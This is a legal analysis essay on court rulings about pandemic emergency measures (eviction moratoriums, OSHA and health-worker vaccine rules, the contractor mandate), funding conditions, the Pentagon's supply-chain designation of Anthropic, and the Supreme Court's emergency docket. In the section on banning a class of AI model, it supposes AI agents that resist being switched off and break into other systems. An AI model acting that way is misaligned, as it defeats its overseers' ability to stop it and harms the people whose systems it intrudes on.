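Breyer also thought the Court should not have decided the eviction case when it did. Under the usual test, the justices leave a lower court's stay in place unless that court clearly and demonstrably erred. Two federal appeals courts had disagreed about the CDC's power, so he thought any error could hardly be demonstrable. He wanted full briefing and argument before the Court settled a question that affected the health of millions. The majority replied that the parties had already briefed it thoroughly two times.

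Much of the disagreement was about which harm would be harder to undo. The landlords in the case had lost thousands of dollars in rent, and Breyer expected the $46.5 billion in rental aid to make up much of it. Tenants could lose their homes while the country was recording about 150,000 new infections a day. The majority stressed that many landlords had modest means and no guarantee of recovering the rent. The slow delivery of the aid supported both sides, because landlords were still waiting for the money and tenants might have been evicted before it came. Programs helped about 290,000 households in June 2021, when some 6.9 million were behind on rent, according to the CDC.

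The evidence suggests that eviction moratoriums saved lives, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The CDC relied on a study of 43 states and the District of Columbia that compared places that lifted their own moratoriums in 2020 with places that kept them. At least 16 weeks after lifting, the places that had lifted them had infection rates about twice as high and death rates more than five times as high. The researchers attributed 433,000 cases and over 10,000 deaths to the end of the moratoriums. They adjusted for mask mandates, school closures and stay-at-home orders, but a fivefold difference in deaths across a whole state is far more than evictions alone could plausibly cause. States that ended their moratoriums early probably differed in other ways, such as how cautious their residents were.

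The federal moratorium kept people housed. The agency cited an estimate that it halved eviction filings compared with the historical average. No one knows how many infections this prevented in late 2021, when vaccines were widely available and a more contagious variant was spreading.

Breyer argued that judges should defer to the CDC on such matters. In June the realtors had told the Court that the moratorium no longer had a public health justification because cases were falling and vaccines were effective. Daily cases then rose fivefold in July, which Breyer took to show how little judges could presume to know about the pandemic's course. The dissenters in the OSHA case similarly argued that officials who know the subject and answer to the president should decide how to protect workers, since judges lack that expertise and accountability.

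The majority answered that expertise and urgency can't supply a power that Congress withheld. In the eviction case, it cited the 1952 steel seizure ruling, which went against President Truman's order even though the government believed it was averting a national catastrophe. The majority was right up to a point, since epidemiologists have no special insight into what Congress meant in 1944. But both statutes make the agency's judgment part of the legal test. Section 361 allows measures the official judges necessary, and OSHA must act if it determines that a grave danger exists. A court that gives the agency's judgment little weight under such a law is arguably also departing from the text.

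The Court stopped the vaccine rule during the Omicron wave. Labor Secretary Marty Walsh said the virus was infecting more than 750,000 Americans a day (AIHA, 2022). He promised to protect workers through an existing inspection program and the general duty clause. OSHA had relied on that clause earlier in the pandemic but had called it inadequate two months before the ruling.

### What a narrower measure could have done

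The CDC tried to narrow its moratorium. The August order stopped applying to a county after two weeks of lower transmission, and Breyer calculated that the same criteria would have covered fewer than a fifth of counties in June. By the day of the ruling, they covered more than 90 percent. The Supreme Court majority called the order indistinguishable from the old one apart from its slightly narrower geography. The majority objected mainly to the kind of thing the CDC was regulating, and limiting the order to certain counties did not address that objection.

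A moratorium limited to tenants who were infected or in quarantine would have been more likely to survive in court. It would have acted on the disease directly, like the 1920 order, and a landlord would have had trouble arguing that isolating the sick is outside the CDC's job. But it would have protected few people. At about 100,000 reported cases a day, a ten-day isolation period would have covered about a million people at a time, only a small share of them facing eviction. It would also have left most of the problem the CDC described unaddressed, because that problem was healthy people moving into crowded homes and catching the virus there.

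Paying rental aid faster would probably have done more for tenants than any lawful CDC order. Congress had already approved the money, so the agencies clearly had the power to spend it. The obstacle was administrative, and some state programs didn't open until early June 2021, more than five months after Congress approved the first $25 billion.

The Court left OSHA more room to issue narrower rules. The majority wrote that "targeted regulations are plainly permissible" where a job or workplace makes the virus especially dangerous. Its examples were researchers who handle the virus and people who work in particularly crowded or cramped places. OSHA had already taken this approach with health care by issuing a separate emergency standard. The vaccinate-or-test rule exempted employers covered by that standard, according to ArentFox Schiff's *OSHA Publishes Emergency Temporary Standard Requiring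 Vaccine-or-Testing for Employers With 100+ Employees*.

Meatpacking fits the Court's description of a crowded workplace almost exactly. In spring 2020, an emergency standard for slaughterhouses could have replaced the voluntary federal guidance with binding rules on spacing, barriers, masks and staying home when sick. It would have had a much stronger legal basis than the 2021 rule, and it would have come before vaccines existed, when these measures were the main protection available.

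In late 2021, a rule limited to crowded workplaces would have saved fewer lives than OSHA estimated for its rule covering 84 million workers, if employers had obeyed both. The narrower rule might still have saved a good share of those lives, because it would have applied where infection was most likely. The broad rule saved few people directly because the Court stopped it three days after its first requirements took effect, although some employers had presumably adopted vaccine policies in anticipation.

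Narrow rules also have drawbacks. OSHA would have had to show which industries were especially dangerous and which controls worked in each, and gathering that evidence takes time. Industries that only just fall under such a rule also tend to complain. The Court commented on targeted rules but did not rule on an actual one, so employers could still have disputed whether the danger was grave or the controls necessary. But if OSHA had written a separate rule for each industry, the rule for meat plants would have stayed in force even if a court had blocked the one for warehouses.

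The government could also narrow the command by tying it to federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2022) notes that on the day the Court stopped the OSHA rule, it let a vaccination requirement take effect for health facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid funds.

### A ban on a class of AI model

The two cases suggest how a court might treat an agency that used a general statute to act against an AI system. Suppose tests show that a widely used class of AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, sometimes resist being switched off and break into other systems. OSHA then issues an emergency temporary standard ordering every employer with at least 100 employees to stop using them.

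The statute's text would give OSHA some support, because "new hazards" is a broad phrase. But a court would probably stay the order, because it would have most of the features that troubled the majority in 2022. People use the same models at home and at school. The likely victims of a break-in are customers, hospitals and other companies, so the danger to employees is only a small part of the reason for the ban. The order would affect tens of millions of workers and impose large costs, and OSHA has never claimed a general power over software.

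Now suppose that OSHA bars employers from letting these models control presses, cranes or industrial robots unless a worker nearby can cut the power. OSHA already regulates injuries from machinery. The danger arises at work, threatens workers, and comes directly from the use the rule restricts. OSHA would still need evidence that the danger was grave, but employers would have a weak argument that the rule fell outside workplace safety.

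The narrower rule would be much more likely to last, but it would not stop the models from breaking into computer networks. Other agencies could restrict the same models in the fields they already regulate, such as medical devices, aircraft and banking. Each restriction would be easier to defend than a general ban, but together they would take longer and leave gaps, because many uses of a general-purpose model fall outside every agency's field.

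Indirect harm would be an obstacle for the CDC too. If a model could help people make a dangerous virus, the agency might try to suspend the model under section 361. But someone would have to ask the model for help, succeed in making the virus and release it before any disease crossed a state line. That chain is at least as long as the one from eviction to infection. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses would address the disease much more directly.

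A general ban on a class of model would be easier to defend in court than the pandemic measures in some ways. Employers could start using the model again if the danger proved exaggerated, whereas an employee can't undo a vaccination. Regulating software is also less clearly the states' business than regulating leases. These differences might persuade an undecided judge. But the majorities in both cases wanted clear words from Congress, and OSHA and the CDC would still have no statute that mentions AI models.

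## Conditions on federal money and contracts

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule but allowed a stricter rule for health care staff, which did not offer weekly tests as an alternative to vaccination. The health department could impose the stricter rule because the facilities had agreed to meet its conditions in return for Medicare and Medicaid money.

The government can't always use federal money to require what it can't order directly. President Biden also put a vaccine requirement into federal contracts, and three of the four appeals courts that considered it ruled against him.

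### What the government can ask for in return

A funding condition is a requirement that a recipient must meet to receive federal money. Unlike a command, it binds only those who take the money, so Congress can use conditions to influence things it may have no power to regulate directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold five percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age itself.

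The courts have placed several limits on such conditions. An agency can add its own requirement to a grant only if a statute lets it do so. Recipients must be able to tell what they are agreeing to when they take the money. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the spending. In the South Dakota case, the drinking age related to highway safety because young people were driving to states where they could drink legally.

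Finally, the federal government may not coerce a state. The South Dakota condition put less than half of one percent of the state's budget at risk. In 2012, seven justices ruled against a law under which states could lose all their federal Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. That money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, so states had no real choice.

Companies can't use that last limit, because it protects the states' independence, but they can rely on the First Amendment. In 2013 the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program.

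### Vaccinating health care staff

The health department's rule, published on November 5, 2021, covered more than 10 million workers. Staff could seek medical or religious exemptions, and the rule left out people who worked entirely from home. A facility that did not comply risked fines and, eventually, expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid. Trial judges in Missouri and Louisiana blocked the rule, and by January their injunctions covered about half the states.

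The government's case rested on a short phrase that, as the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) explains, lets the secretary set conditions he "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The secretary had found that at least 35 percent of staff remained unvaccinated in many facilities, and that infected staff could pass the virus to patients who were often old or already ill. The link from unvaccinated staff to infected patients is much more direct than the link from eviction to infection that the CDC relied on.

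The majority also considered the department's existing conditions, which governed how soon a doctor must examine a newly admitted patient, how hospitals handle organs for transplant, and what they must do to control infectious disease. It accepted that a vaccine requirement went further than any of these, but said the department had never faced an infection problem of this size. In the eviction case, by contrast, the Court had counted the lack of a comparable precedent against the CDC.

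One of the majority's arguments, quoted in George Washington University's *Biden v. Missouri; Becerra v. Louisiana*, is weaker. The majority treats the overwhelming support of health workers and public health organizations as a sign that the rule was a "straightforward and predictable" use of the power. That support can't show what Congress meant when it wrote the law, but it does suggest that the facilities had fair notice, since many health workers already had to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles.

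Four justices dissented. Thomas (2022), in *Biden v. Missouri*, argued that the department had pieced its power together from scattered provisions, some of them mere definitions, and that Congress would have spoken clearly before letting an agency force a vaccine on millions of people. The text partly supports him, because the phrase about patients' health and safety doesn't appear for every type of facility. The majority replied in a footnote that the types without similar wording employed less than 3 percent of the workers. In a separate dissent, Justice Alito objected that the department had skipped public comment. The majority accepted the secretary's explanation that waiting would endanger patients during the winter.

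Seven justices either supported both vaccine rules that day or opposed both. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh opposed OSHA's rule and supported the health department's, so their votes accounted for the different outcomes.

The ruling was another interim order, but this time the government prevailed in the later litigation. The Eighth Circuit vacated the Missouri injunction, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal. The Department of Health and Human Services withdrew the rule in the summer of 2023.

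### The contractor mandate did not survive

The government never enforced the federal contractor mandate, as the law firm NT Lakis noted after the one appeals court ruling in the mandate's favor. Summaries of the pandemic sometimes still group the mandate with the health care rule, as a condition on money that the courts allowed.

On September 9, 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which required new federal contracts to include a clause obliging the contractor to follow guidance from a federal task force. The guidance called for the vaccination of nearly all employees who worked on a federal contract, in connection with one, or at the same site. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers.

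No statute mentioned vaccination, so Biden relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the president issue the policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, and whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" system of government purchasing. The government argued that vaccinated workers miss fewer days, which lowers contractors' costs, keeps projects on schedule and so gives the government better value. Earlier presidents had used the Act to set requirements for contractors' wages and to make contractors check their employees' right to work in the United States.

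Trial judges blocked the order in several cases, and a judge in Georgia did so nationwide in December 2021. Four appeals courts then ruled.

| Appeals court | Date | Ruling | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit | August 2022 | Against the order, but limited the nationwide injunction to the plaintiffs | Government announced it would not enforce the order anywhere |
| Fifth Circuit | December 2022 | Against the order, in a case from three states | None |
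| Sixth Circuit | January 2023 | Against the order, with an injunction limited to the plaintiffs | None |
| Ninth Circuit | April 2023 | For the order | Vacated as moot in December 2023 |

The Sixth Circuit read the Act as a law about how the government buys, which lets the president make purchasing efficient but not manage the health of a contractor's staff. The Fifth Circuit worried that if fewer sick days were enough to justify a requirement, a president could also require contractors' employees to lose weight. It applied the major questions doctrine, as the Eleventh Circuit did in substance when it looked for clear language from Congress.

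The Ninth Circuit rejected these arguments in *Mayes v. Biden* (Bennett, 2023). It held that the major questions doctrine restrains agencies, not the president, and that in any case the government was only setting terms for its own purchases. The court said the Act gave the president "necessary flexibility and broad-ranging authority" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2023).

Biden revoked the order on May 9, three weeks after the Ninth Circuit ruled for the contractor mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). A judge of that court had asked for a vote on rehearing the case, and the request was still pending in December, when the Supreme Court vacated the judgments in three other vaccine cases that had become moot. The Ninth Circuit followed that example on December 28 and vacated its opinion in *Mayes*. This left three appellate precedents against the contractor mandate and none for it.

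The health department could justify its vaccination requirement as protecting the patients its program serves. The contractor order had no comparable link to what the government was buying, although the Ninth Circuit was right that a buyer normally chooses its terms. A clause requiring vaccination only for contractors who entered federal buildings or treated federal patients would have had a closer link.

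Two other mandates show how much the wording of the authorizing law matters. The health department required vaccination for staff of Head Start, a preschool program for poor children, under a law that lets it set standards for the program. Judges in Texas and Louisiana held that those standards did not extend to vaccination and blocked the rule in 25 states. Biden also ordered federal employees to be vaccinated, and a Texas judge blocked that order in January 2022. The White House said that 98 percent of employees had been vaccinated or had asked for an exemption by then. The order's legality was never settled, because the case became moot and the Fifth Circuit (2024) told the trial court to vacate its injunction.

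### Terms for AI that agencies buy

Federal agencies already attach conditions to the AI they buy. White House budget office guidance from April 2025 directs them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. An executive order that July also required the language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that violates this requirement may have to pay for its model's removal.

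"Neutral" is vague, and a vendor might argue that the condition controls speech. Otherwise, such terms are fairly safe legally because they describe the product the government is paying for. The government could use similar terms to require safety tests, prompt incident reports, or protection against theft of the model's weights.

A contract term covering everything a developer does would be riskier. If an agency bought a chatbot and required safety tests on every model the company sold to anyone, it would need to explain how those tests made government purchasing more efficient. That explanation would be stronger than the one for vaccines if the models shared code and weights, since a flaw in one could then affect the others, but it would be weak if they shared neither.

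Developers can also make a separate product for the government. Anthropic supplies national security agencies with a version of its model called Claude Gov, which has different usage rules from the public model. A condition limited to the government's version might therefore do little to make the public version safer.

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has used its contract terms to loosen the restrictions that developers place on the use of their AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Contract terms can also be used to require safety measures, so their effect on safety depends on what the buyer wants.

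### Broadband money and state AI laws

The Trump administration has also tried to use grants to influence state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered tying broadband money to a pause on such laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the idea. In December the president signed an order directing the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.45 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. The order applied to the roughly $21 billion left after states had paid for their networks.

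The limits on funding conditions apply unevenly here, and coercion would be hard to prove. California's whole share of the program, for example, was about $1.9 billion, while the state's annual budget is more than $300 billion. Losing the remaining money would hurt the state, but it could still refuse the conditions.

The administration's biggest problem is whether it has the authority to impose this condition. Congress created the program in 2021 to connect homes and businesses to the internet, and the law does not mention AI regulation, though it gives the Commerce Department discretion over some uses of leftover money. The administration also argues in the order that conflicting state laws could hold back AI services that depend on fast networks. But a state could answer that it joined the program with no notice of this condition, and that the Senate had just rejected something similar.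 In the eviction case, the Supreme Court majority likewise treated Congress's failure to act as a point against the agency.

A new law could solve the notice problem for future grants. Congress could offer states extra money for AI oversight and require them to adopt a common testing standard in return. The condition would then clearly relate to the spending.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

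Anthropic accepted most of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" requirement but would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When it refused the Pentagon's ultimatum in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the department keep a company's products out of sensitive systems.

On February 27, the president posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3. It was the first time the government had applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

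The determination relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) finds that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that the company did not fit the first statute's definition, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

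The evidence against the government was unusually direct. Its entire analysis of the risk was a four-page memorandum written three days after the public announcements. The memorandum attributed the growing danger partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned that the company might disable its model during an operation, but the government later conceded that Anthropic had no access to its models after delivering them. On March 4, the day after the determination, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

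The department also skipped steps that the statute and its own rules required. It never explained to Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but an official who was negotiating the contract wrote it instead.

Under the second statute, a 2018 procurement security law, challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, and the majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

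The judges disagreed about the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. The majority held that manipulating something need not involve a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deception by "nefarious actors". CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, fears that the ruling lets the department treat openly negotiated license terms as a security threat.

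Henderson's reading resembles the Supreme Court's approach in the eviction case, where the majority used a list of specific measures to narrow the accompanying general words. The Washington majority's best textual answer is probably the phrase "extract data", since people can extract data without malice. But the context still seems to favor Henderson, because few people would say that a supplier manipulates a product by stating its terms before the sale.

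The two statutes are worded differently, so both courts could in principle be right about the definitions. The different wording does not explain their disagreement over the Constitution. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, but the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit and gave the Pentagon more deference on national security than Lin did.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the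 Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on, but the California ruling against the government-wide ban and the boycott still stands.

### Leverage over a developer with other customers

The health department had great leverage over hospitals because few could survive without Medicare and Medicaid. The Pentagon had much less leverage over Anthropic. Their agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and in February 2026 the company put its annual revenue rate at $14 billion, so losing the agreement would have cost it less than one percent of its revenue.

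Most of the financial pressure came from what other companies might do. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet the government conceded in court that no statute authorized the most forceful part of the threat, Hegseth's order to military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

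Anthropic did not change its terms even under that threat. A condition works better on a company that wants the government's business and has competitors ready to accept the condition. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. If several developers compete for a large contract, a safety requirement could become normal practice among them, but it would give the government no leverage over a developer that sells it nothing or has already published its weights.

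Agencies can offer developers more than payment. They grant clearance for secret work, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting, and the certification developers need to handle sensitive data. A company that lost either would mostly lose government business, so the threat of withdrawal adds little leverage over a company that can do without that business. Access to land and power might matter more. In January 2025 Biden signed an order offering federal sites for AI data centers, with security conditions in the leases, though Trump revoked it that July. Such conditions could influence a developer that was short of electricity, but they have to be in the lease before the company builds.

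### When a condition becomes punishment

Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also argued in Washington that a government that doesn't like the model can choose not to buy it.

Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and as a ruler. As a customer, it can insist on its terms and end a contract when the supplier refuses, and courts give it extra room even when speech is involved. A permanent ban across all agencies and an order telling other companies to stay away from Anthropic went well beyond that. She found that the measures were designed to make an example of Anthropic.

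The Pentagon has a serious argument for doing more than refusing to buy Claude. Its contractors build Claude into their own products, so the department could still rely on a model it had rejected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders shouldn't have to accept. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His argument justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, including parts that subcontractors supply, but it doesn't justify stopping a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

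The government's motive can also make an otherwise lawful step unlawful. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not answer yes or no, though she thought existing law settled the question.

An agency imposing safety conditions on AI developers could avoid most of these problems by setting the same terms for every vendor before the sale and making loss of the contract the penalty for breaking them. To exclude a company after that, it would normally have to disclose its unclassified reasons and let the company respond first. Courts allow an exception when the danger is urgent. Officials facing a dangerous model would have a stronger claim to that exception than the Pentagon, which planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

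## How quickly the courts acted

The CDC's first eviction order protected tenants for 330 days, although the Supreme Court's reasoning a few weeks after it expired implied that it had been unlawful from the start. OSHA's vaccinate-or-test rule lasted one day before an appeals court suspended it. The effect of an emergency measure therefore depends partly on how fast its opponents can get a court order.

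### From application to order

The Supreme Court normally decides a case after months of written argument and a public hearing. Its emergency docket, also known as the shadow docket or interim docket, skips most of this. A party that the lower courts have turned down files an application, which the Supreme Court's *A Reporter’s Guide to Applications* defines as a request for emergency action addressed to an individual justice. Each justice handles requests from certain regions, and the law professor Steve Vladeck explains that this justice can grant or deny almost any of them alone. In practice, the full Court usually decides the important ones, and five votes are enough.

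If even a few days' delay would matter, the justice can first issue an "administrative" stay to give the other justices time. In August 2026, Chief Justice Roberts issued a one-sentence administrative stay that let construction of a new White House ballroom continue. Vladeck (2026), in *Irreparable Harm, “Administrative” Stays, and the White House Ballroom*, complains that the Court seems to have no standard for issuing such stays.

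The other side then gets a deadline to respond, which can be very short. In the second eviction case, the realtors applied on Friday, August 20, 2021. Roberts gave the government until noon on Monday, the realtors replied on Tuesday, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on Thursday.

The Supreme Court weighs the same factors as any other court asked for a stay. In *Trump v. California* (2026), it described the applicant's likelihood of winning and its risk of irreparable harm as the most critical. The Court also seems to expect the case to raise a significant legal question. Justice Barrett made a similar point in October 2021, when the Court refused to block Maine's vaccine requirement for health workers. She suggested that the justices should consider whether a case deserved full review before granting emergency relief.

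The Supreme Court rarely hears argument on emergency applications. It did so only four times between 1971 and mid-2025, by one count in the Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026). The Court made an exception for the COVID-19 vaccine rules. Its *Order in Pending Cases* (2021) allotted one hour to the two OSHA applications, and it heard them on January 7, 2022.

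The resulting order is often an unsigned paragraph that gives no reasons and no vote count. Observers have to infer the votes from the justices who choose to note a disagreement. In June 2021, four justices noted that they would have ended the eviction moratorium. Ending it required five votes, so Howe (2021) concluded in *Divided court leaves eviction ban in place* that the other five had voted to keep it.

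An order suspending a rule helps everyone the rule covers, including people who never sued. After the Court stayed the OSHA rule, it dismissed a separate application from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because the foundation already had what it wanted (the Supreme Court's *No. 21A249*). The stay would last until the appeals court had decided the case and the Supreme Court had dealt with any further appeal (SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*). A refusal to act settles much less. Justice Breyer pointed out in August 2021 that the Court had barely explained its refusal in June, so that refusal could not have decided whether the moratorium was lawful.

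### How long each measure lasted

The number of days below is measured from the date each measure took effect, except for the contractor mandate, which is measured from the date the president signed it. A court order blocking a measure is included only if it covered at least one whole state.

| Measure | Start | First block | Supreme Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eviction order | September 4, 2020 | 243 days (May 5, 2021), but immediately put on hold | 298 days (June 29, 2021): left in force |
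| Second eviction order | August 3, 2021 | 23 days (August 26, 2021) | 23 days (August 26, 2021): ended |
| OSHA vaccinate-or-test rule | November 5, 2021 | 1 day (November 6, 2021) | 69 days (January 13, 2022): suspended |
| Health care worker rule | November 5, 2021 | 24 days (November 29, 2021), in ten states | 69 days (January 13, 2022): allowed |
| Contractor mandate | September 9, 2021 | 82 days (November 30, 2021), in three states | None |

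Judges in Texas and Tennessee ruled against the first eviction moratorium in February and March 2021, but their rulings applied only to the landlords who had sued or to part of one state.

OSHA lost so quickly partly because of where its opponents could sue. Challenges to its standards go straight to the appeals courts. Opponents filed in every federal circuit, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, so they needed only one sympathetic court to act first. The Fifth Circuit did, and its stay lasted 41 days, until the Sixth Circuit (2021) lifted it on December 17. OSHA also had a poor record in court. In *BST Holdings, L.L.C. v. OSHA*, the Fifth Circuit noted that OSHA had issued only ten emergency standards in fifty years, and that only one of the six challenged in court had survived.

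The contractor mandate lasted longer before a judge blocked it, probably because it reached companies gradually, as agencies signed or renewed contracts.

The Supreme Court can rule on an emergency application within a week. Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, a statistical page on the Court's docket, puts the median wait for a ruling at 7 days in the term that began in October 2020 and 11 days in the next term. The Court took 26 days to rule on the first eviction application, 27 on OSHA's rule and 6 on the second eviction order.

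### Why the second eviction order fell so fast

The realtors who eventually won sued in November 2020 and asked the trial court for a final judgment, which they did not get until May 2021. The judge then put her ruling on hold, although she thought the government would probably lose on appeal. She reasoned that the government only had to raise a "serious legal question" because the other factors favored it. The appeals court left the hold in place and considered the government's case somewhat stronger than she had.

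The application reached the Supreme Court on June 3, when the eviction moratorium had less than a month to run, and the CDC extended it by another month while the justices were considering the case. Blackman, a law professor, complained that nobody needs 19 days after the government's response to write a one-paragraph opinion. He suspected the Court of hoping that the moratorium would lapse and end the case. There is no direct evidence of that motive, but the delay helped the government. Kavanaugh voted to leave the moratorium in place because it had only a few weeks left. If the Court had ruled immediately on the extended moratorium, about two months would have remained.

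That last comparison needs care because the CDC didn't announce its extension until June 24. If the Court had ruled within a week of the application, the order would still have been due to expire at the end of June, and Kavanaugh might well have voted the same way.

Justice Kavanaugh wrote in his Supreme Court opinion that the CDC would need "clear and specific congressional authorization (via new legislation)" to extend the eviction moratorium past July 31. He wrote only for himself, so the opinion was not binding, but it mattered for what came next because the CDC could not win without his vote.

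On the day the CDC issued its August 2021 eviction moratorium, President Biden told reporters that most constitutional scholars he had consulted doubted it would survive in court. He added that the litigation would probably give officials more time to distribute rental aid.

The renewed moratorium lasted 23 days. The realtors already had a final judgment, so they could ask the courts to lift the hold on that judgment instead of starting a new case. The trial judge felt unable to lift it but cited Kavanaugh's opinion as a reason to think the government would lose. The U.S. Supreme Court majority noted that the government had by then had three more months to distribute the aid, so that reason for keeping the moratorium had become weaker, while landlords' losses had grown.

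### How deference shrank in the worship cases

Lawsuits over limits on worship show how the justices' attitudes changed over a longer period. These cases raised a different legal question, whether state orders violated the First Amendment, but the Court again had to decide quickly how far to trust officials' judgment about the virus.

In May 2020, a California church asked the Supreme Court to block a state rule that limited attendance at worship to 25 percent of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. The Court refused by five votes to four in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Chief Justice John Roberts, the only justice in the majority to explain his vote, wrote that the Constitution leaves such decisions mainly to elected officials. He thought judges should be especially reluctant to interfere while the facts were changing and much about the disease was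 uncertain.

Justice Ginsburg died that September, and Justice Barrett replaced her. On November 25, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with outbreaks, again by five to four. Essential businesses in the same areas could admit as many people as they liked. Governor Cuomo had already eased the limits on the churches and synagogues involved, but the majority ruled anyway because he could reimpose them at any time.

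By April 2021 the Supreme Court was giving officials very little room to restrict worship. California limited gatherings in private homes to three households, whether people met to pray or to have dinner. In *Tandon v. Newsom*, five justices blocked the state from applying the limit to religious gatherings. They held that a restriction on worship must pass the strictest constitutional test if the state treats any comparable secular activity better, and they compared prayer at home with shopping and haircuts. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that the right comparison was with secular gatherings at home, which California treated the same way.

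The change in the Court's rulings between May and November 2020 was due entirely to its new member, Justice Barrett. The four justices who had dissented in May joined her to form the November majority, and the four who remained from the May majority dissented.

The passage of time also affected the rulings, though less. In July 2020, Justice Alito argued that courts should expect officials to write more careful rules as they learned more about the disease. In February 2021, Roberts voted to block California's complete ban on indoor worship in some areas, writing that deference "has its limits." He still voted to let the state keep a 25 percent limit on attendance and a ban on singing.

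The Court still deferred to governments in some cases after *Tandon*. It refused to block Maine's vaccine requirement six months later, and three months after that it allowed the federal vaccine requirement for health care workers. But a government planning a long emergency measure can't assume that the judges will be the same, or as patient, by the end of it.

### The argument over fast rulings

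Critics object that the Court decides too much on too little information and explains too little afterward. Bannon (2026) found in *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* that the Court had sided with the administration in 80 percent of its emergency rulings, often without giving reasons. A ProPublica analysis, listed among Techdirt's *emergency docket* stories, found that in the term beginning in October 2024 the Court for the first time decided more cases through emergency rulings than after argument. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government may have brought only its strongest cases, so the success rate alone is weak evidence of favoritism.

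Some justices share the concern about haste. Justice Thomas has said that the Court's way of handling these cases "is not a thorough way." In a 2024 pollution case, Justice Barrett urged particular caution where the record is long and technical. A dispute over whether an AI model is dangerous would almost certainly have such a record.

The main defense of the Supreme Court's quick rulings is that waiting also determines whether a rule applies in the meantime. OSHA meant its emergency rule to last six months, less time than the Court would have needed to hear the case in the ordinary way. If the Court had refused to act, employers would have had to comply with a rule it thought unlawful until the rule ended. Justice Kavanaugh argued more generally in 2025 that a major federal policy can spend several years in litigation, and that the country often needs one answer about whether the government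 can enforce it during that time. Justice Barrett has also defended short orders, arguing that a full opinion written in haste could lock the Court into a position before it hears the whole case.

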